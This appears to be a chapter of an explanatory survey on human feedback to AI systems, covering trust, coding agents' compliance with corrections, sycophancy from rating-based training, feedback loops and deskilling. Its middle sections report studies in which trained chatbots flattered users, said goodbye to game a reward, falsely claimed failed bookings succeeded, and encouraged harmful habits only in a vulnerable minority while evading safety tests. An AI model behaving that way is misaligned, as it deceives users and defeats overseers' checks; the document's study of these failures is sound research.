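Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to trust a system more if it improved after they corrected it. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs, in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 photographs.

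About half of the participants had to fix every wrong box. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections, and added a 45-second pause between rounds to make this believable. The other participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and knew their answers would go to the researchers. Within each group, some people saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and some saw it stay at 80%.

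People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it appeared to improve. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. With only about 25 people in each of the six groups, the study could have missed a smaller benefit from seeing the system improve. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes more effort than approving a correct answer, so people remember the mistakes better.

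The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. People who adjusted a forecast had chosen to use the model, their adjustment counted towards their own bonus, and they never saw which individual forecasts were wrong. People who corrected the face detector had to do so, dealt with one obvious mistake after another, and gained nothing from the corrected photograph. People may like being able to fix an output they depend on, and dislike having to work on a system for some later benefit. If so, a clerk who retags a misfiled letter would lose less trust in the program than one who has to clear a queue of training examples. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so this remains a guess.

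### Sliders that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control*, a study of social media feeds, found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

The placebo effect of control settings now looks much smaller than it first did. The original study found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that only shuffled them. Hsu and colleagues estimated that having a control setting raised satisfaction by 0.13 points. One reason is that only 28% of the people with the fake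 slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8% to 12%.

People who can see that their input was ignored may be worse off than if nobody had asked for it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research from the 1990s in which people trusted a team leader less if the leader ignored their suggestions. Their own experiment didn't clearly show the same effect with a machine. Participants whose system got worse after their corrections trusted it about as much as those whose system improved, and they weren't clearly less likely to believe it had used their corrections. In fact, the system had used nobody's corrections. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to how much influence they have, and whether a correction works has to be tested directly.

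### Does the assistant make the change?

Programmers try to control what coding agents produce. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the finished changes. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either better code or less careful checking.

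Users can always discard code, but asking a model to change something may not work. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, databases and software tool use. In one task, a customer who is buying four bags considers buying two instead, then either switches to two or stays with four. The total should be $150 for two bags and $300 for four.

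| How the user gave the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 92% |
| Spread over several messages | 55% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions | 51% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 50% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from spreading the task over several messages. But a change that the user had considered and rejected lowered accuracy by another eight points, even though it left the task unchanged. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or replaced details. Mentioning and rejecting a change within a single message also lowered accuracy, from 92% to 84%. A user who has changed their mind several times may therefore do better to start again with one complete request.

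Models can also fail to act on good feedback about a mistake. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested models with feedback from a second model that had access to nearly complete correct answers, and they still couldn't fix all their errors. Newer models do better when the user supplies the answer, though even the large model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested didn't fix a few errors.

### Will it remember next time?

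If a model has no memory of past conversations, a correction lasts only until the conversation ends. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) describes a test in which researchers objected to harmful answers from several AI models. Every model acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism. The researchers then gave four of the models the original prompts again in new conversations, on the same day and a week later. These models answered at least 99% of the prompts, as they had before the corrections.

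Memory features help, but the assistant has to recognize what is worth saving. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on long simulated histories, which included what an assistant should have learned about working with a particular user. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96% of the questions correctly when given the relevant memories, but only 70% when it had to write, update and search its own. The model that took the most thorough notes recorded only 24% of the points in the reference notes.

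Assistants also save things that users never agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* describes tests in which two agents stored some of their own suggestions that the user had not responded to. They recorded 86% to 100% of these stored suggestions as confirmed facts. The user may then have to correct a preference they never expressed, and doing so in conversation may not be the best way. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports tests of agents that had saved a user's mistaken claims. Telling the agent to edit its notes reduced later errors more than taking the claim back in conversation did. For one agent, two instructions to edit its notes lowered the failure rate from 35% to 30%.

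Preferences that change without an announcement are even harder for models to follow. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who, over six months of conversation, mentioned events such as a promotion but didn't say how those events had changed their preferences. The best of 25 models picked the reply that suited the user's current preferences 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the reply that suited the old preference. The questions were deliberately hard, since the researchers had discarded any that models could answer without the conversation history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points, so telling an assistant outright about a new preference is worthwhile.

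### Having the rule and following it

An assistant may store a correction, find it again and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built 19 coding tasks from corrections that real users had given to coding agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. They then measured how often six models followed the users' preferences in a new task:

- With no record of the corrections, 32%.
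- With a memory tool that searched past corrections, 43%.
- With all the rules written in the input, 55%.
- With only the relevant rules in the input, 54%.
- With the relevant rules and an automatic check on whether the agent had followed them, 70%.

Removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so the models weren't simply failing to find the right rule in a long list. Some repeated the rule in their plan and then broke it. Zhou and colleagues turned the checks into a tool that learns rules from a user's corrections and can send work back to the agent for revision. In one test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 93% of the preferences it should have followed with the memory tool and 39% with the new tool. That is a large improvement, but a user would still have to repeat many corrections.

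Programmers can also write standing instructions in a file, often called AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against the code that agents had written in real projects. Agents always followed 54% of the instructions and never followed 37%, and average compliance was 60%. The results for single instructions are unreliable because about a quarter of them had only one relevant change to check. The researchers used automatically written scripts to judge compliance, and only 71% of the scripts in a sample measured the instruction correctly. Compliance also does not prove that the file had any effect. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the models followed nearly a third of the preferences without having seen them.

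The length of a session may matter too. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that compliance with a simple instruction tended to fall as the agent wrote more code, while the size of the configuration file made no detectable difference. It recommends using software to repeat the rule during the session and to check the finished code. A programmer who can set up such checks has firmer control over future output than one who can only repeat the correction.

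### When users disagree

Personal notes and instruction files let two users of one model get different results, but training shared weights usually favours the majority. Suppose 70% of programmers want short comments in their code and 30% want long ones, and each accepts only the kind they want. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a suggestion with short comments gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and one with long comments gets 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, training keeps making short comments more common, even past a 70–30 split, because long comments still get a lower average reward. The minority end up with almost nothing they wanted, even though their clicks are all in the data. The reward is also the same whether a preference is mild or strong.

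A company can solve this particular problem with personal settings, but some decisions have to be the same for everyone. An online community either removes a comment or leaves it up. Developers often train models for such decisions on examples that several people have labelled, and keep only the majority's label for each. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, note that in tasks such as spotting abusive comments, up to a third of expert labellers disagree about an average example. They propose that whoever runs the system should choose openly whose labels count:

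1. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate a new comment.
2. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups.
3. The program repeatedly draws labellers who fit that description and predicts their ratings.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

A made-up example shows how much the second step matters. Suppose 80 of 100 labellers would rate a comment 1 out of 4 for abusiveness, and the other 20, who belong to the group it insults, would rate it 4. The average is 1.6, so a site that removes comments scoring 2 or more would leave this one up. If the moderator instead chose a jury with equal numbers from the two groups, the average would be 2.5 and the site would remove the comment, even though nobody had changed their opinion.

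Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to put together juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in a large existing data set, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed 14% of the model's decisions. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows a moderator how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

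But the moderator still decides what counts as good. The jurors don't see the new comment. The program predicts what they would have said, and its predictions can be wrong. The jurors also have no say in which juries include them. Gordon and colleagues describe the method as progress when a well-intentioned person uses it. They mention another project, WeBuildAI, that gives the people affected more power. Each participant designs a model of their own views, and a larger algorithm gives every model one vote. The participants then have a direct say in what the system should aim for, although somebody still has to decide who takes part.

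## How can feedback make a model worse?

Training can use only the feedback that people actually give. Users sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and reviewers sometimes approve mistakes. Training on such feedback can make a model worse even while its measured results improve.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

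OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

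As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal is added with weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.7 + 0.8w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody decided that it should.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (which gives different users different versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI didn't test specifically for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added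 to training, so they were a poor way to detect problems with it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

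It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new reward.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta has published a comparison of that kind for a similar signal, the heart reaction that users can add to a chatbot's reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chatbot, each trained with rewards for helpfulness, safety, and how likely a reply was to receive a heart, as predicted by a reward model. Only the weight on the heart reward differed between versions. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

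| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 10,000 replies | 10 | 11 | 12.8 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and got more hearts, but scored lower for helpfulness and safety. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished, a clear case of reward hacking.

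As a remedy, Han and colleagues tested several weights and chose a lower one. They also suggested, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness.

Hearts did predict whether people kept using the chatbot. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher if the share of the chatbot's first-day replies to them with a heart was ten percentage points higher. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust, and said they were more likely to use it again. Using the model also made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Replacing thumbs ratings with a measure of whether users return may therefore keep the same bias toward flattery.

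Users can't correct for flattery they don't notice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices solve problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and found that they largely failed to notice the sycophancy. One participant got no alternative ideas from the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed this on not having asked open-ended questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable after it correctly told them their theory was wrong. Training on this rating would have penalised the better answer.

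### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In a simple case, every answer that agrees with the user earns d more reward than every answer that corrects the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

exp(kd)

where k measures how strongly training favours high rewards. (It is 1/β in the earlier formula for the ideal policy.)

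Suppose d is 0.5 and a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If k is 2, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, and the model agrees 40% of the time. If k is 4, it agrees 65% of the time. A model that starts by agreeing once in 1,000 times would still agree less than 1% of the time, even with k at 4. Amplification therefore depends on a tendency the model already has.

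Real answers of each kind earn a range of rewards. With gentle training, agreement rises or falls depending on which kind has the higher average reward. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the rewards of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example, the penalty is 0.5. To use this method, a developer needs to be able to detect when an answer endorses a false belief.

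In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) investigated where sycophancy originates by running three tests of it on three openly documented models at each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

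These results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory reasonably well, since preference training can amplify a tendency that comes from earlier stages. They don't rule out harm from thumbs ratings, because the models learned from fixed collections of preferences rather than live feedback. The choice of test matters too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its original answer.

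Developers have since reduced sycophancy but not eliminated it. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Willison quotes a 2026 passage in which Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The two companies measured different things, so their figures aren't comparable.

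*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but worries that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce a subtler kind.

### Pleasing the users who are easiest to please

In the earlier example of long and short code comments, the model served only the majority because it couldn't tell its users apart. A model that can tell them apart can give each group whatever that group rewards, which is useful for code comments but dangerous if some users reward harmful answers.

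Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played users who wanted emotional support, a travel booking, advice about a risky action, or an answer to a political question. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current version of the model and trained it on the ones that these simulated users had rated especially well or badly.

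Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the software failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

For the emotional-support task, the researchers also created two kinds of user. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use. The minority's background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions gave no hint of gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

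Such a small share is enough because the model can treat the two groups differently without losing reward. Encouraging everyone would reduce its reward from the other 98%, so it earns the highest reward from both groups by encouraging only the 2%.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support task. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with such users as 2% of the total, probably because the tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

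The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They call their set-up for advice about risky actions unrealistic, and the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. The results extend to a larger model with 27 billion weights, but that model is also small and old by current standards.

Later evidence from real users is only suggestive. In Meta's test, training on reactions increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but this doesn't show that the chatbot singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. Memory could let a model recognise which users are easily pleased.

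### Mistakes that enter the records

A *self-reinforcing error* is a mistake that people let pass, that the system records as correct, and that the model then learns again in training. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers see its answers, correct 40 of the errors and miss the other 60, so 6% of the recorded labels are wrong. The model's original answers match these records in 960 cases (900 correct answers plus 60 missed errors), so its accuracy appears to be 96% when it is actually 90%.

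| Errors that reviewers miss | Wrong labels in the records | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 6% | 96% | 90% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% | 90% |

When reviewers get worse at catching mistakes, they make fewer corrections, so the model appears to improve. A manager who sees fewer corrections each month can't tell from that figure whether the model is making fewer mistakes or the staff have stopped looking for them.

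Retraining on these records could improve the model, because the reviewers fixed 40 errors. A model that learned the records perfectly would be wrong on about 6% of similar cases instead of 10%. But the reviewers probably miss the same kinds of error each time. If the 60 missed errors all involve a plausible but wrong account code, the new model will repeat them and the reviewers will pass them again. The model will then appear 100% accurate in the records when it is right in only 94% of cases, and further rounds of retraining won't help. The model will get worse if these records replace better ones, such as an older archive in which people mislabelled only 2% of cases.

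A rise in overall accuracy can also hide a growing bias. In an experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier learned partly from labels supplied by its earlier versions. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. Accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model supplied half of the labels and by 1.6% when it supplied 80%. In both cases, the model became more biased towards labelling images as dogs, and this bias grew faster when it supplied 80% of the labels.

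### How much do suggestions sway people?

The share of errors that reviewers miss depends on automation bias, and the evidence on how strongly it affects labellers is mixed. In the experiment described by Samu and colleagues, AI suggestions made people's labels more alike. But in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), labellers corrected many of the fixed suggestions they saw for certain types of tweet, which suggests that they stayed critical.

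The paper warns that people may be less critical of suggestions that adapt to their own earlier labels. After only 40 more labels, each person's adapted model disagreed with the fixed one on at least ten tweets. One labeller accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, while another, whose model had changed less, accepted more than anyone else in the second round. An office has to measure its own reviewers' miss rate because it can't take that rate from a study like this.

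### When a prediction changes the outcome

In a hospital, a prediction can change what happens to the patient, so even an accurate record of the outcome may mislead the next model. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), using about 31,000 records from an intensive care unit in Boston. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours, then updated the models every year until 2019.

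One study assumed a worst case in which, whenever a model wrongly predicted death, doctors moved the patient to palliative care and the patient died, so the prediction was recorded as correct. The models got worse as they learned from these records, but their performance could look stable or even improve when measured against the same records.

Several choices affected how quickly this happened:

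- Alarm threshold. The threshold with the best initial score gave false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter one, with 9%, generally led to better predictions after 2002.
- Size of the model. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the largest network deteriorated much more than the simplest model, because it could fit the wrong labels more closely.
- Old data. Frequent updates did no more damage than rare ones if each used all the data so far, but they did more damage if the system discarded older records.
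- Corrections. Correcting half of the false alarms at random protected the model better than raising the threshold until there were half as many. A higher threshold removes only borderline false alarms, whereas random corrections also remove confident ones.

Of the remedies that Adam and colleagues compared on the hospital data, retraining only on cases the model had not flagged worked best. Methods for finding individual wrong labels did poorly, and on a set of credit records they did no better than chance at finding labels the model had corrupted. A *silent trial*, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its predictions, can't reveal the problem because hidden predictions don't affect anyone's treatment.

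Real hospitals don't turn every false alarm into a death, so the effect should be smaller there. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests a similar remedy for models in clinical use: when a hospital retrains a model, leaving out outcomes that the model may have influenced could reduce the bias.

Correct predictions can also mislead the next model. When a model flags a patient who then recovers after treatment, the record shows somebody with alarming symptoms who turned out fine. A new model trained on many such records may rate similar patients as low-risk, and doctors who rely on it may not treat them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated updating of this kind can worsen a model's actual performance even when the method of fitting it to data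 improves. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a later study that reports similar findings and recommends tracking the people a model's predictions have affected.

### Deliberate misuse

Some people give bad feedback on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that was meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the posts repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the episode is only partly an example of a model learning from bad feedback.

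Misuse of ratings is harder to see, because it can change a model's weights without producing a public post. Han and colleagues report that some of the reactions Meta collected were adversarial. Filtering out reactions that encouraged unsafe answers barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on heart reactions. Some users in the conversations that Liu and colleagues studied thanked a chatbot for breaking its rules, which can have the same effect even when users don't intend to change the model.

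Williams and colleagues add that users could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only with people who match their own profile. General safety tests would probably miss this, as they missed the behaviour aimed at 2% of simulated users.

### Checks made without the model's answer

An office can measure its reviewers' miss rate by having people label a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. In the example with 1,000 cases, a blind check of 400 should find about 40 errors, which puts the model's error rate at roughly 7% to 13%. Reviewers who could see the answers would find only 16 of those errors, missing 60% of them and putting the error rate at 4%. This assumes that the blind labels are right, so the office should have a second person check the disagreements.

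The office should keep these 400 cases out of training and use them to test each new version. It also has to replace them from time to time, since new kinds of cases will appear.

Adam and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, though they didn't test it. For a random sample of patients, doctors would record their opinion before seeing the model's prediction and again immediately afterwards. The difference would show how much the model had influenced them, and the hospital could leave cases with unreliable predictions out of later training.

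An office that mostly reviews cases the model has flagged also has to adjust for that selection when it estimates the model's error rate. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes adding some randomness to which cases trigger an alert, then giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected. In simulations, this recovered the model's true performance. Suppose an office reviews all 200 flagged cases and a random 5% of the other 800, and finds 30 errors in the first group and two in the second. Each randomly chosen case stands for 20, so the estimated error rate is (30 + 2 × 20)/1,000 = 7%, though this is very rough because the random sample contained only two errors. Without the weights, the estimate would be 32/240, or 13%.

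*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* found that AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks cases by risk, is misleading when the model's predictions influence later labels. The false-alarm rate was a more reliable sign that the model was getting worse.

Some errors come to light later without a special check, as when a supplier disputes a payment or a programmer has to undo a change. These outcomes can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, but they arrive slowly, and some mistakes never come to light. Outcomes are also unreliable if the model influenced them, as with the deaths in the hospital simulation.

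### Limits, staged release and rollback

A developer can limit how much any one user's feedback counts. Suppose 50 accounts each submit 400 ratings, which together make up 20,000 of the 100,000 ratings in a training round. If the developer counts at most five ratings from each account, those 50 accounts contribute 250. If no other account submitted more than five, the 50 accounts' share falls from 20% to about 0.3%.

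The calculation assumes that the people behind those accounts don't open thousands more. A limit also discards useful feedback from an expert who makes many careful corrections. It wouldn't have prevented the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, which didn't depend on anyone giving an unusual amount of feedback.

Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage only if the developer measures the right thing. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot with a correlation of 0.95. But a developer who used that score alone to approve releases would have preferred the version that said goodbye too often, so Han and colleagues recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that had not shown up in its other measures, which is a reason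 to let such testers delay a release.

A rollback can then limit how long a bad version stays in use. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, and the change to the system prompt reduced the harm in the meantime. But as with a faulty update to Tab, the developer also has to leave users' feedback on the bad version out of the training data, or the next version may learn the same fault.

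## Do people lose skill when their job is to correct?

Blind checks and corrections both depend on people who can still do the work without the model. But reviewing gives them practice in recognizing wrong answers and little practice in producing their own. An accountant who codes invoices from scratch has to choose each account, while one who reviews a model's codes has to notice when an account looks wrong.

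Reviewers also get less practice as the model improves. Suppose an accountant reviews 200 invoices a month and the model gets 10% of them wrong. The accountant has 20 errors to correct. If training on those corrections cuts the error rate to 1%, only two remain, and the accountant may go weeks without correcting anything. Those remaining errors are probably harder to spot, because training removed the common ones first, so reviewers can be out of practice when they most need the skill.

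How well correcting maintains a person's skill depends on the job. A clerk who tags letters mostly needs to recognise the right tag, so correcting tags is reasonable practice for tagging. A programmer who can spot a faulty line may still be unable to write the program.

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the work. Trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the ability. Medical educators now call this *never-skilling*, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). People can also gain a skill by working with a model. To tell which has happened, researchers have to test people without the model, because they may do good work only with its help.

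### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they began using an AI system that marks suspected polyps (growths in the bowel) on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

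The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The doctors were receiving a model's help, not correcting it. They could ignore an area it marked, but Budzyń and colleagues don't describe the system learning from those reactions. The researchers suspect that the doctors came to rely on the marks and were less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI to help find polyps.

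A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and several things changed at once. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The number rose partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that haste or fatigue from the extra work could explain the fall.

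Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The fall was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. Some of it may therefore have happened without AI, since an unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one.

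The examinations with AI provide another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, no better than the 28.4% before the clinics had AI. Perhaps the doctors' attention had slipped so far that the AI's marks couldn't make up for it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection rates, both with and without AI.

Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

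### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies to test what happens when doctors stop using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

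| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well afterwards as they had at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything lasting. They were also receiving help from the model rather than training it.

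Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The two results also differ less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, since their last phase came nearly two years after they joined. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

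The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors and didn't assign their training at random.

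### Learning a programming library

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

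Programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't clearly faster, partly because some people spent a long time talking to the assistant, including one who spent 11 minutes writing questions.

The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, all of which people need to check code written by AI. The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest for finding errors. During the tasks, a typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI had run into one. If people learn to spot mistakes by making them, a reviewer who has never done the work may be poor at reviewing it.

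Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
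| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

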